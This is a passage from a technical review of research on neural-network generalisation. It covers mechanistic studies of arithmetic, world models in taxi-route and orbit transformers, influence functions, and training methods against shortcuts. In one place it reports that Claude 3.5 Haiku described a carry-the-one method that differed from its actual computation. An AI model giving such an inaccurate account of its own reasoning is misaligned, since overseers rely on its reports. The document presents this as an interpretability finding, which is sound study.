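B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test data differs from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so a high value doesn't mean the model will do badly. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone is at least B, so the bound allows any result from perfect to the worst possible. New combinations have no overlap with the training data, so Δ is 1 and the failures in the table don't follow from the theorem.

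When the researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which about 0.015 percent of the examples were of the unseen kind, performance on the new combinations improved quickly. They take this as a sign that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. But so few examples could hardly have taught the models the operations. The models probably knew both operations already and had to learn only that the second instruction can vary.

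The failures were similar at all model sizes tested, so a lack of weights is unlikely to be the cause. Goedecke, who criticised the paper on his blog, notes that the researchers trained a small transformer with about 600,000 weights, which may not be representative of large models. The current version of the paper covers networks trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

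The training data is a more serious limitation. A network with 3 billion weights gets no more variety than a tiny one if both train on the same three combinations of two operations. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on only a few tasks also failed on new ones, while those trained on tens of thousands could solve them. Training the letter models on thousands of operations, with some combinations held out, would show whether they fail because of how they reason or because their training data did so little to favour a general method.

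## What networks compute inside, and which documents they draw on

Networks that use different methods can give identical answers on a test, as the four predictors for addition modulo 5 did on their training pairs. Testing them on more questions may reveal the difference. Researchers can also examine what a network computes between question and answer, or estimate which training documents made the answer more likely.

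### Testing a claimed mechanism

For each input, every unit in a network produces a number called its activation. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict some quantity, such as the sum of two numbers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

To check that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with a technique called activation patching, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They ran a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. Then they ran the original prompt with one part of the model's activations replaced by the recorded ones. If this makes 158 less likely and 38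 more likely, that part probably helps to produce the answer. A related technique, ablation, sets activations to zero or to their average. If a part handles only certain inputs, ablating it should cause errors mostly on those.

### Adding angles on a circle

The most complete account of a learned mechanism comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs in the addition table modulo 113. The network learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out how it computed the answers.

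The network represents numbers as angles. In addition modulo 5, each number would be a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, further around a circle than the one before. To add 2 and 4, you add 144 and 288 degrees to get 432, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, so the answer is 1. Because a full turn ends where it began, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 5.

The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines two numbers with these identities:

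cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, it then calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113 equals 1, its highest possible value, only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. But at frequency k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

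When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the others made it slightly better. They also replaced the network's scores for the possible answers with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and this too reduced its error on new pairs. These results would be hard to explain if the formula were only a description that happened to fit.

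The researchers then looked for the same mechanism in earlier versions of the network. It had grown gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The sudden jump in accuracy, known as grokking, came later, as weight decay removed the stored answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked how a mechanism develops during training.

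The mechanism works for any pair of numbers from 0 to 112, but its angles are specific to addition modulo 113. The network would have to learn new angles to add modulo 97. So a network can learn a rule that works for every input in its original task and still fail a counterfactual version of that task.

### Neurons with partial rules

Large language models seem to add and subtract in a less orderly way. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them, mainly Llama3-8B, on two-number problems. They used only numbers and answers that fit in a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

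About 200 neurons (individual units) in each middle and later layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder when divided by a particular number, or to a pattern in its digits.

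A simplified example shows how such neurons can together produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, another raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only the score of 158.

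The researchers sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit its pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve some of the problems that fit the pattern, partly because the other types still supported the right answer. Ablating neurons of several types that fit the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

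They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising every sum or following a single algorithm. The small network differs less from these models than this suggests, because it also adds up several signals, none of which clearly separates the right answer from all the others. The main difference is that each of the small network's cosines is correct for every pair of numbers, whereas each of the models' neurons covers only some pairs, often imperfectly.

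The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The errors may therefore come from weaker support rather than from too few matching neurons. This explanation is tentative because there were only 50 problems of each kind and the difference was small.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

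Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They used it to trace which features influence each other and the answer, then tested these influences by changing activations in Haiku itself.

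Claude uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and gets about 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The last digit comes from a memorised table of one-digit sums. Claude applies this table well beyond questions with a plus sign. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

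When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. A model's explanation of its method is therefore not good evidence of how it got the answer.

The researchers say that their approach gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The substitute model is also an imperfect copy. The last digit of a year changed as predicted, which is good evidence for that part of the account but doesn't test the estimate of the sum's size.

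The three mechanisms predict different errors when the numbers change. Some of these predictions follow from the accounts but are not among the tests in the three studies:

| Mechanism | Should still work | Should cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Angles on a circle (small network) | any new pair from 0 to 112 | a different modulus |
| Neurons with partial rules (Llama3-8B) | most new pairs of small numbers | scattered pairs for which the neurons give the right answer too little support |
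| Rough size and last digit (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | most new pairs of two-digit numbers, even in unfamiliar settings | a poor estimate of the size, which would give the right last digit but the wrong tens |

### Other formats, operations and longer numbers

A model may answer "7 + 5 =" correctly but fail when the same sum appears in a story. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether models use different neurons for the two forms. In three Llama-3 models, they identified the most important neurons separately for bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a small set used for all three.

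Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including over 97 percent of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model has one mechanism for all three formats but doesn't always activate it properly.

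A simpler explanation of this result is that the researchers copied the finished answer along with the method, since the copied activations come from the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons carry the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate it in the same way.

Longer numbers require other steps. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from 2025, writes its answers one digit at a time from the left. It therefore needs to know what to carry from columns it has not reached yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds column is the whole-number part of

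14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

which is 1. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model add three ten-digit numbers and found that its activations change smoothly with this value, instead of jumping from one carry to the next. They propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of the value and then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98, a little noise can push it past 1, and the digit will be too high by one. As this account predicts, the errors were most common when the value was close to a whole number.

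Two sums of the same length can differ in difficulty because of their exact digits. When researchers change the numbers in a question, some of the accuracy drop may come from the new sum being harder, even if the model has memorised nothing.

Findings about one arithmetic operation extend only partly to others. In Llama3-8B, about 45 percent of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations matter only for that operation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), another study of addition and subtraction, says there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. These experiments also provide little evidence about how a model decides what to calculate, which was the main problem for Gemma2-9b-it on the longer GSM-Symbolic questions. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

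### Taxi routes and the map behind them

We can compare how a model does sums with the single right method, but other tasks may also require an accurate picture of a situation, such as a street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the starting point, the destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. The models never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

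One model was trained on the shortest taxi routes between pairs of intersections. For new pairs, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the taxi's current position from the model's activations 91 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there, so the model should accept the same continuations. The model trained on shortest routes passed 10 percent of the time, and a model trained on random routes passed half the time. When the researchers drew the map that the second model's directions implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

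They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's next direction with another legal one. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 percent. Its training routes average about 40 steps, so only about a third of routes would include a detour at that rate. Most routes with a detour must therefore have failed.

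The random-route model coped much better, and Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that it contains an accurate map. From its activations, they could identify nearly every intersection and work out which one came next in each direction. They also changed the activations to represent the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model usually gave the correct direction from the new position. It was therefore using the map, not just storing information from which a probe could rebuild one.

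The next table combines results from both studies (in percent):

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | With 1% random detours | With 50% random detours | Next intersection correctly read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 0 | 23.5 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 96 | 52 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 97 | 89.2 |

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the random-route model's mistakes to losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model may confuse the current intersection with another. It then gives a direction that would be legal at that other intersection but isn't at the taxi's real position.

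Vafa and colleagues had considered whether a model with the right map might be making slips. They added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. But a model that confuses particular intersections with similar patterns is not making random errors, so this check doesn't rule out the new explanation.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The score on the test with two routes to the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but many failures remained.

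The original conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest routes, which gave excellent directions without an accurate map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers help considerably on this task. But too few layers can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on shortest routes with varied street lengths had 48 layers, as many as the random-route model, and its map was still poor. Random routes are less useful as directions, but they pass through the same places in many more ways, so memorising stretches of road helps less. This fits the regression experiments in which transformers learned a general method only after training on enough different tasks.

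### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. The force between the Sun and a planet is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems and asked whether it had learned this law. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation.

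The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should learn this from a few examples, but the predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

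Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas from the search program don't show that it calculates any of these laws, because the program always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple one. The failure to learn the force from examples is better evidence that the model wasn't already using it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons for the failure. The first is how the transformer received positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two, and the model never learned their order precisely. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on them well.

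The second reason is how many past positions the model could use. The researchers trained new models on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added to make them more stable. When the models could use 100 past positions, probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly and the force less well, but when they could use only two, probes read the force better than the dimensions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and the force determines how the velocity changes.

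The models with more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so nothing in training favoured Newton's law. Fitting an ellipse and applying the law of gravity both work on an undisturbed orbit. If something pushed the planet, the old ellipse would no longer fit, but the law of gravity would still apply. Good predictions of undisturbed orbits therefore can't show which method a model uses.

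Liu and colleagues used probes but did not change the activations to see whether the predictions changed too. Their results show which quantities are easy to read in each model, but not that the model calculates the next position from them.

### Which documents influence an answer

Another way to distinguish memorisation from a general method is to check which training documents influenced an answer. If the model recalled the answer, a few documents that contain it should have a large influence. If the model applied a method, the influence should come from documents that explain or use that method, even if they contain different numbers and a search for matching text would miss them.

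Retraining the model without each document, as for Feldman's memorisation score, is far too expensive for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead. They start from a hypothetical change: if training had given this document slightly more weight, how would the model's weights have shifted, and would that have made the answer more likely? The estimate is

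influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the document, f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇ is how much each changes when each weight changes. H describes how steeply the total training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. Where it rises steeply, a single document can't move the weights much, because moving them would increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

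Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For the smaller one, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so they approximated it. They treated the layers as independent, left out the weights that control attention, and estimated H from 100,000 documents. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they used a sample of five million documents with 2.5 billion tokens.

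To check the method, the researchers ranked the documents in a smaller fine-tuning set by influence, removed the most influential ones and retrained a model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The approximations therefore preserve some information about influence, at least at that scale.

For each model, the researchers compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent, for the answer:

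| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The researchers found that the sample did contain results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents ranked outside the top 500.

A document that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. This was clearest for questions about the slope of a line through two points. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. Factual questions mostly had no influential documents in common.

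Similar wording could also make the same documents influential for several questions. To test this, Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. They mostly found no such link between these questions, but they attribute some of the original link to the layout of the written steps.

The main weakness is the sample, which might be missing a few rare documents that contain the exact answers and matter most. The researchers consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to multiply small numbers.

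Even accurate influence scores can't show whether a model uses a general rule or a set of heuristics, because a page that explains slopes could strengthen either. The researchers also chose only types of mathematical problem that the models solved at least 80 percent of the time, so the scores show what influences mostly successful reasoning, not what goes wrong when a model fails.

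## Training that makes behaviour less brittle

On the rewritten GSM8K questions, Phi-2's accuracy drop disappeared when a computer did the calculations, which suggested that arithmetic errors had caused the drop. Changes to training can test explanations in the same way. If a network fails because its training data never separated a shortcut from the rule, examples that separate them should help. If it has learned the right feature but gives it too little weight, increasing that weight should be enough. A remedy that works supports an explanation but doesn't prove it, because most remedies change several things at once.

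### Pairs that differ in one condition

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, trained a small model to choose actions under written rules. It scores every possible action and picks the highest-scoring one instead of generating text. One version processes the situation, the rules and an action together. A faster version processes the actions separately, so it can reuse the results for other situations. With 17 actions to choose from, the first version always picked the one the rule required, while the faster version did so 24 percent of the time.

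The researchers then gave the faster version more training, on pairs of situations that differ in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, in which case the model must refuse. One request is on time and the other is late. The list of actions is the same for both and always includes the tempting wrong one. For comparison, another copy of the model received extra training on unrelated data. All the tests below used rules that were not in the training data (accuracy in percent):

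| Test | Before | After unrelated training | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in new wording | 51 | 27 | 99 |
| Both situations in a pair right | 30 | 29 | 98.7 |
| An exception combined with a threshold | 42 | 48 | 73 |
| New type of rule: several conditions | 43 | 61 | 100 |
| New type of rule: order of priority | 64 | 60 | 73 |

Before this training, the model got 55 percent of the single situations right. Two independent answers with that accuracy would both be right 30 percent of the time, so the original score on pairs is no evidence that the model was tracking the condition.

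The new score shows that the model now does, but not that it reads the policy. Both examples in each pair have the same policy and differ only in the situation, so a model that has learned to refuse anything late would pass without reading the policy. Ruling this out would require keeping the late request and changing the policy to allow late payments. Rajput and colleagues call this the decisive test but have not yet run it.

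The improvement also didn't clearly carry over to real rules. On 36 short questions about insurance, company policies and contracts, the faster version got 18 right both before and after the training, while the version that reads everything together got 31. On 29 harder questions, the faster version went from 12 to 14. The researchers then replaced 40 percent of the invented rules in the training data with questions about real privacy policies. Accuracy on one set of contract questions was 77.7 percent with this mix, compared with 87.0 percent after more training on invented rules alone. On another set, it was 80.0 percent compared with 96.3 percent. Either the privacy policies or the smaller number of invented rules could have caused the lower accuracy.

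### More varied photographs

Nobody designed CLIP's training data to contain such pairs, but its photos from the web are much more varied than ImageNet's. CLIP loses about 6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12. To compare models of different accuracy, researchers use a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

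Here β is the line that predicts an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy on the changed photos from its accuracy on the original photos. A model above the line does better on the changed photos than expected from its accuracy on the originals.

CLIP differs from those networks in several ways. It trained on 400 million photos, learned from captions instead of category labels, used a different loss, and receives the category names as text when it classifies a photo. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these factors separately. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one network on the photos with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photos with category labels. The network trained with captions stayed close to the usual line, so captions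 alone don't explain CLIP's advantage.

They also did the reverse with a collection of 15 million captioned photos. They searched the captions for category names, used these as labels and discarded the rest of the text. Without any language model, a network trained on these labels performed about as well as one trained on the same collection with CLIP's method. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a smaller random sample lowers accuracy but leaves a network on the same line. This leaves the choice of photos as the main cause.

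The experiments don't show which kind of variety matters. The networks trained on ImageNet photos with captions reached at most 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison depends on the result also holding for much better models. Variety does not remove every shortcut either, since CLIP models still do worse on animals in front of unusual backgrounds.

### Training for the worst group

When developers know the shortcut, they can change how much each example counts. In Waterbirds, the two rare groups are the birds on the wrong background. Let L_g be the average loss on group g, n_g the number of training photos in it, and n the total. Ordinary training minimises

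Σ (n_g / n) L_g

so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1 percent of the total. Worst-group training instead minimises

max over g of L_g

At every point in training, the group with the highest loss is the one that matters, however small it is.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and found that it often fails with the usual training settings. A large network can memorise all its training photos, including the rare ones. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, and the new objective has almost nothing left to improve. The researchers therefore made memorisation harder, either with much stronger weight decay or by stopping training early. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds (in percent):

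| Settings | Ordinary training: training photos | Ordinary training: new photos | Worst-group training: training photos | Worst-group training: new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

The columns for ordinary training support the idea that the network uses the background for most photos and memorises the exceptions. When it could no longer memorise easily, it got most of the rare training photos wrong, although its average accuracy on new photos stayed above 93 percent. Accuracy on the worst group of new photos was highest, at 84.6 and 86.0 percent, when the researchers combined worst-group training with less memorisation. They also used a set of celebrity photos where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. With the usual settings,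 worst-group training left accuracy on the worst group at 41.1 percent, the same as ordinary training. With strong weight decay, worst-group training raised it from 37.8 to 86.7 percent.

Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. With strong weight decay, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore proposed adding an allowance to each group's loss:

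max over g of (L_g + C / √n_g)

where C is a constant that the developer chooses. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the allowance is about eight times as large as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training pushes their loss lower.

All of this requires someone to label the groups in the training data, and so to know what the shortcut is. That is easy when researchers have pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves, but in hospital X-rays often nobody has noticed it.

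### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background might never have learned what the birds look like. Or it might have learned this and let the background outweigh it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these by showing Waterbirds networks the birds on a plain grey background. The next table gives accuracy on the worst group (in percent):

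| Training photos | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It still recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had learned the right feature, but the background was overriding that feature.

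This suggests a repair that needs little computation. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of photos with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, slightly above the 91.4 percent for worst-group training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background does help classify ordinary photos.

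The Waterbirds argument is weakened by the fact that these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit above a photo of a car or truck, like those in the experiments on simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit, and a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well. It could when the digit matched 95 or 99 percent of the time. A network can therefore learn a feature and still ignore it in its answers, but when a very simple cue always matches the label, the network may also fail to learn the feature.

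How well retraining the last layer works also depends on the quality of the earlier layers. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network followed the shape 21.4 percent of the time. Training a new last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 percent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, in medical images, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to misleading cues.

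### A card game with new face values

For language models, the main debate is whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given solutions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with a card game. The model gets four cards and must use each number once to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new values. With a queen, a 6, a 4 and a 2, a correct answer in training is 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 24. In the test, the same method gives 12 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 26, and a correct answer is 12 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 24.

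The researchers also trained models to follow directions through a city, and changed either the rule or the images in both tasks. Each comparison started from one version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and gave both methods equal computation (results in percent; the second row counts single steps, not whole routes):

| Task and change | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
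| Card game: new face values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation: left and right instead of compass directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Card game with images: red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images: new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Imitation made the models worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made them better. But the card game score was still poor, at 15 percent, and part of the gain came from letting the model retry. During reinforcement learning, a checking program flagged wrong answers and the model could try again. Accuracy under the new face values rose by 5.99 points when the model had up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first, because the base model didn't produce answers in a usable form, and it could not fix a model that had already been trained by imitation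 for too long.

### When the instructions never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues investigated why imitation failed. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompt gave them new names, such as an asterisk for "up". Models trained on answers without any working scored zero.

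The researchers then gave the models the same new instructions but graded the answers by the old ones, and a Qwen model now scored 93 percent. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. An instruction that is the same in every example doesn't help predict the answer, so training doesn't reward a model for attending to it.

If this is the cause, varying the instructions should fix the problem. Lin and colleagues replaced the command names with random words in each training example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the solutions. The results for the Qwen model in Sokoban were (percent solved):

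| Training | Familiar puzzles | Commands renamed with random symbols | Larger grid with two boxes | New instructions, marked by the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

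Training on varied instructions fixed the failures on new names but not those on harder puzzles, where worked reasoning helped more. The two kinds of failure therefore seem to have different causes.

In the card game, the fixed prompt explains only part of the original failure. Training with varied face values raised a Llama model's accuracy from 0 to 64 percent when all face cards counted as 5, but only to 6 percent when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in the original study. The training data had no numbers above 10, so the second test introduced unfamiliar numbers as well as a changed rule. Worked reasoning without varied face values raised accuracy on that test to 86 percent.

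Imitation with both improvements beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test, but not on the five-card version of the card game, where the Llama model scored 23 percent with imitation and 37 percent with reinforcement learning. The worked solutions came from another model that had gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. So the results show that a model can learn robust behaviour by imitation, but they don't show that anyone could have produced such good examples without reinforcement learning.

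### Reinforcement learning and altered rules

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model follows a changed rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on MATH and then tested them on problems with an altered rule. One problem defines average speed as time divided by distance and describes a car that travels 120 kilometres in two hours. The car's average speed should then be 1/60, but a model's answer was 60. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

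Faulty problems can explain only a little of this. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5 percent unsolvable and 7 percent ambiguous. A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't use this set to test the original models or any models trained by imitation, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning made the models better or worse at following altered rules. The result is compatible with the card game study, where models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation but still failed to solve most of the changed problems. It also fits the explanation from Sokoban, because ordinary MATH problems don't redefine familiar rules and so do little to teach a model to check for new ones.

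Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on increasingly different ones. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar, which they call a performance inversion. The shrinking benefit is believable, but each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems and could be chance.

The researchers also trained models on the MATH test questions. With reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 74.0 percent on the test, the same as when it trained on the official training questions. With imitation, it scored 64.2 percent after training on the test questions and 42.0 percent after imitating worked solutions to the training questions. The researchers see the lack of a difference under reinforcement learning as a flaw in the benchmark. It may also mean that this amount of reinforcement learning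 makes the model memorise few individual answers. Imitation was a weak point of comparison, however, because both of its scores were below the 68.8 percent the model had scored before any of this training.

### What makes imitation carry over

Two studies from 2026 examine a different kind of generalisation, from mathematics to other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models to imitate long written reasoning on 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved a lot in mathematics but little in science and programming, and had got worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had reported the same result. But when training continued for eight passes, its scores in other subjects dipped and then rose above where they had started. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose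 from 44.1 to 63.3 percent.

Seeing the same examples repeatedly helped more than seeing new ones. With the same number of training steps and examples per step, models scored 59.9 percent on the science questions after eight passes through 2,560 problems, and 46.8 percent after one pass through all 20,480. Long reasoning seems to take several passes to learn, even though we would usually expect repetition to encourage memorisation. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, the models eventually got worse at everything.

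The content of the examples mattered less than their form. The researchers also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. This raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 14.7 to 41.7 percent, although the game needs only basic arithmetic. Training on varied mathematics problems with short, clean solutions raised it only to 17.0 percent. The Countdown solutions repeatedly try an approach, check it and start again, which helps with many kinds of problem. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or nothing from the long mathematics solutions and kept writing very long answers. It seems to have copied the style of careful reasoning without learning much of the reasoning itself.

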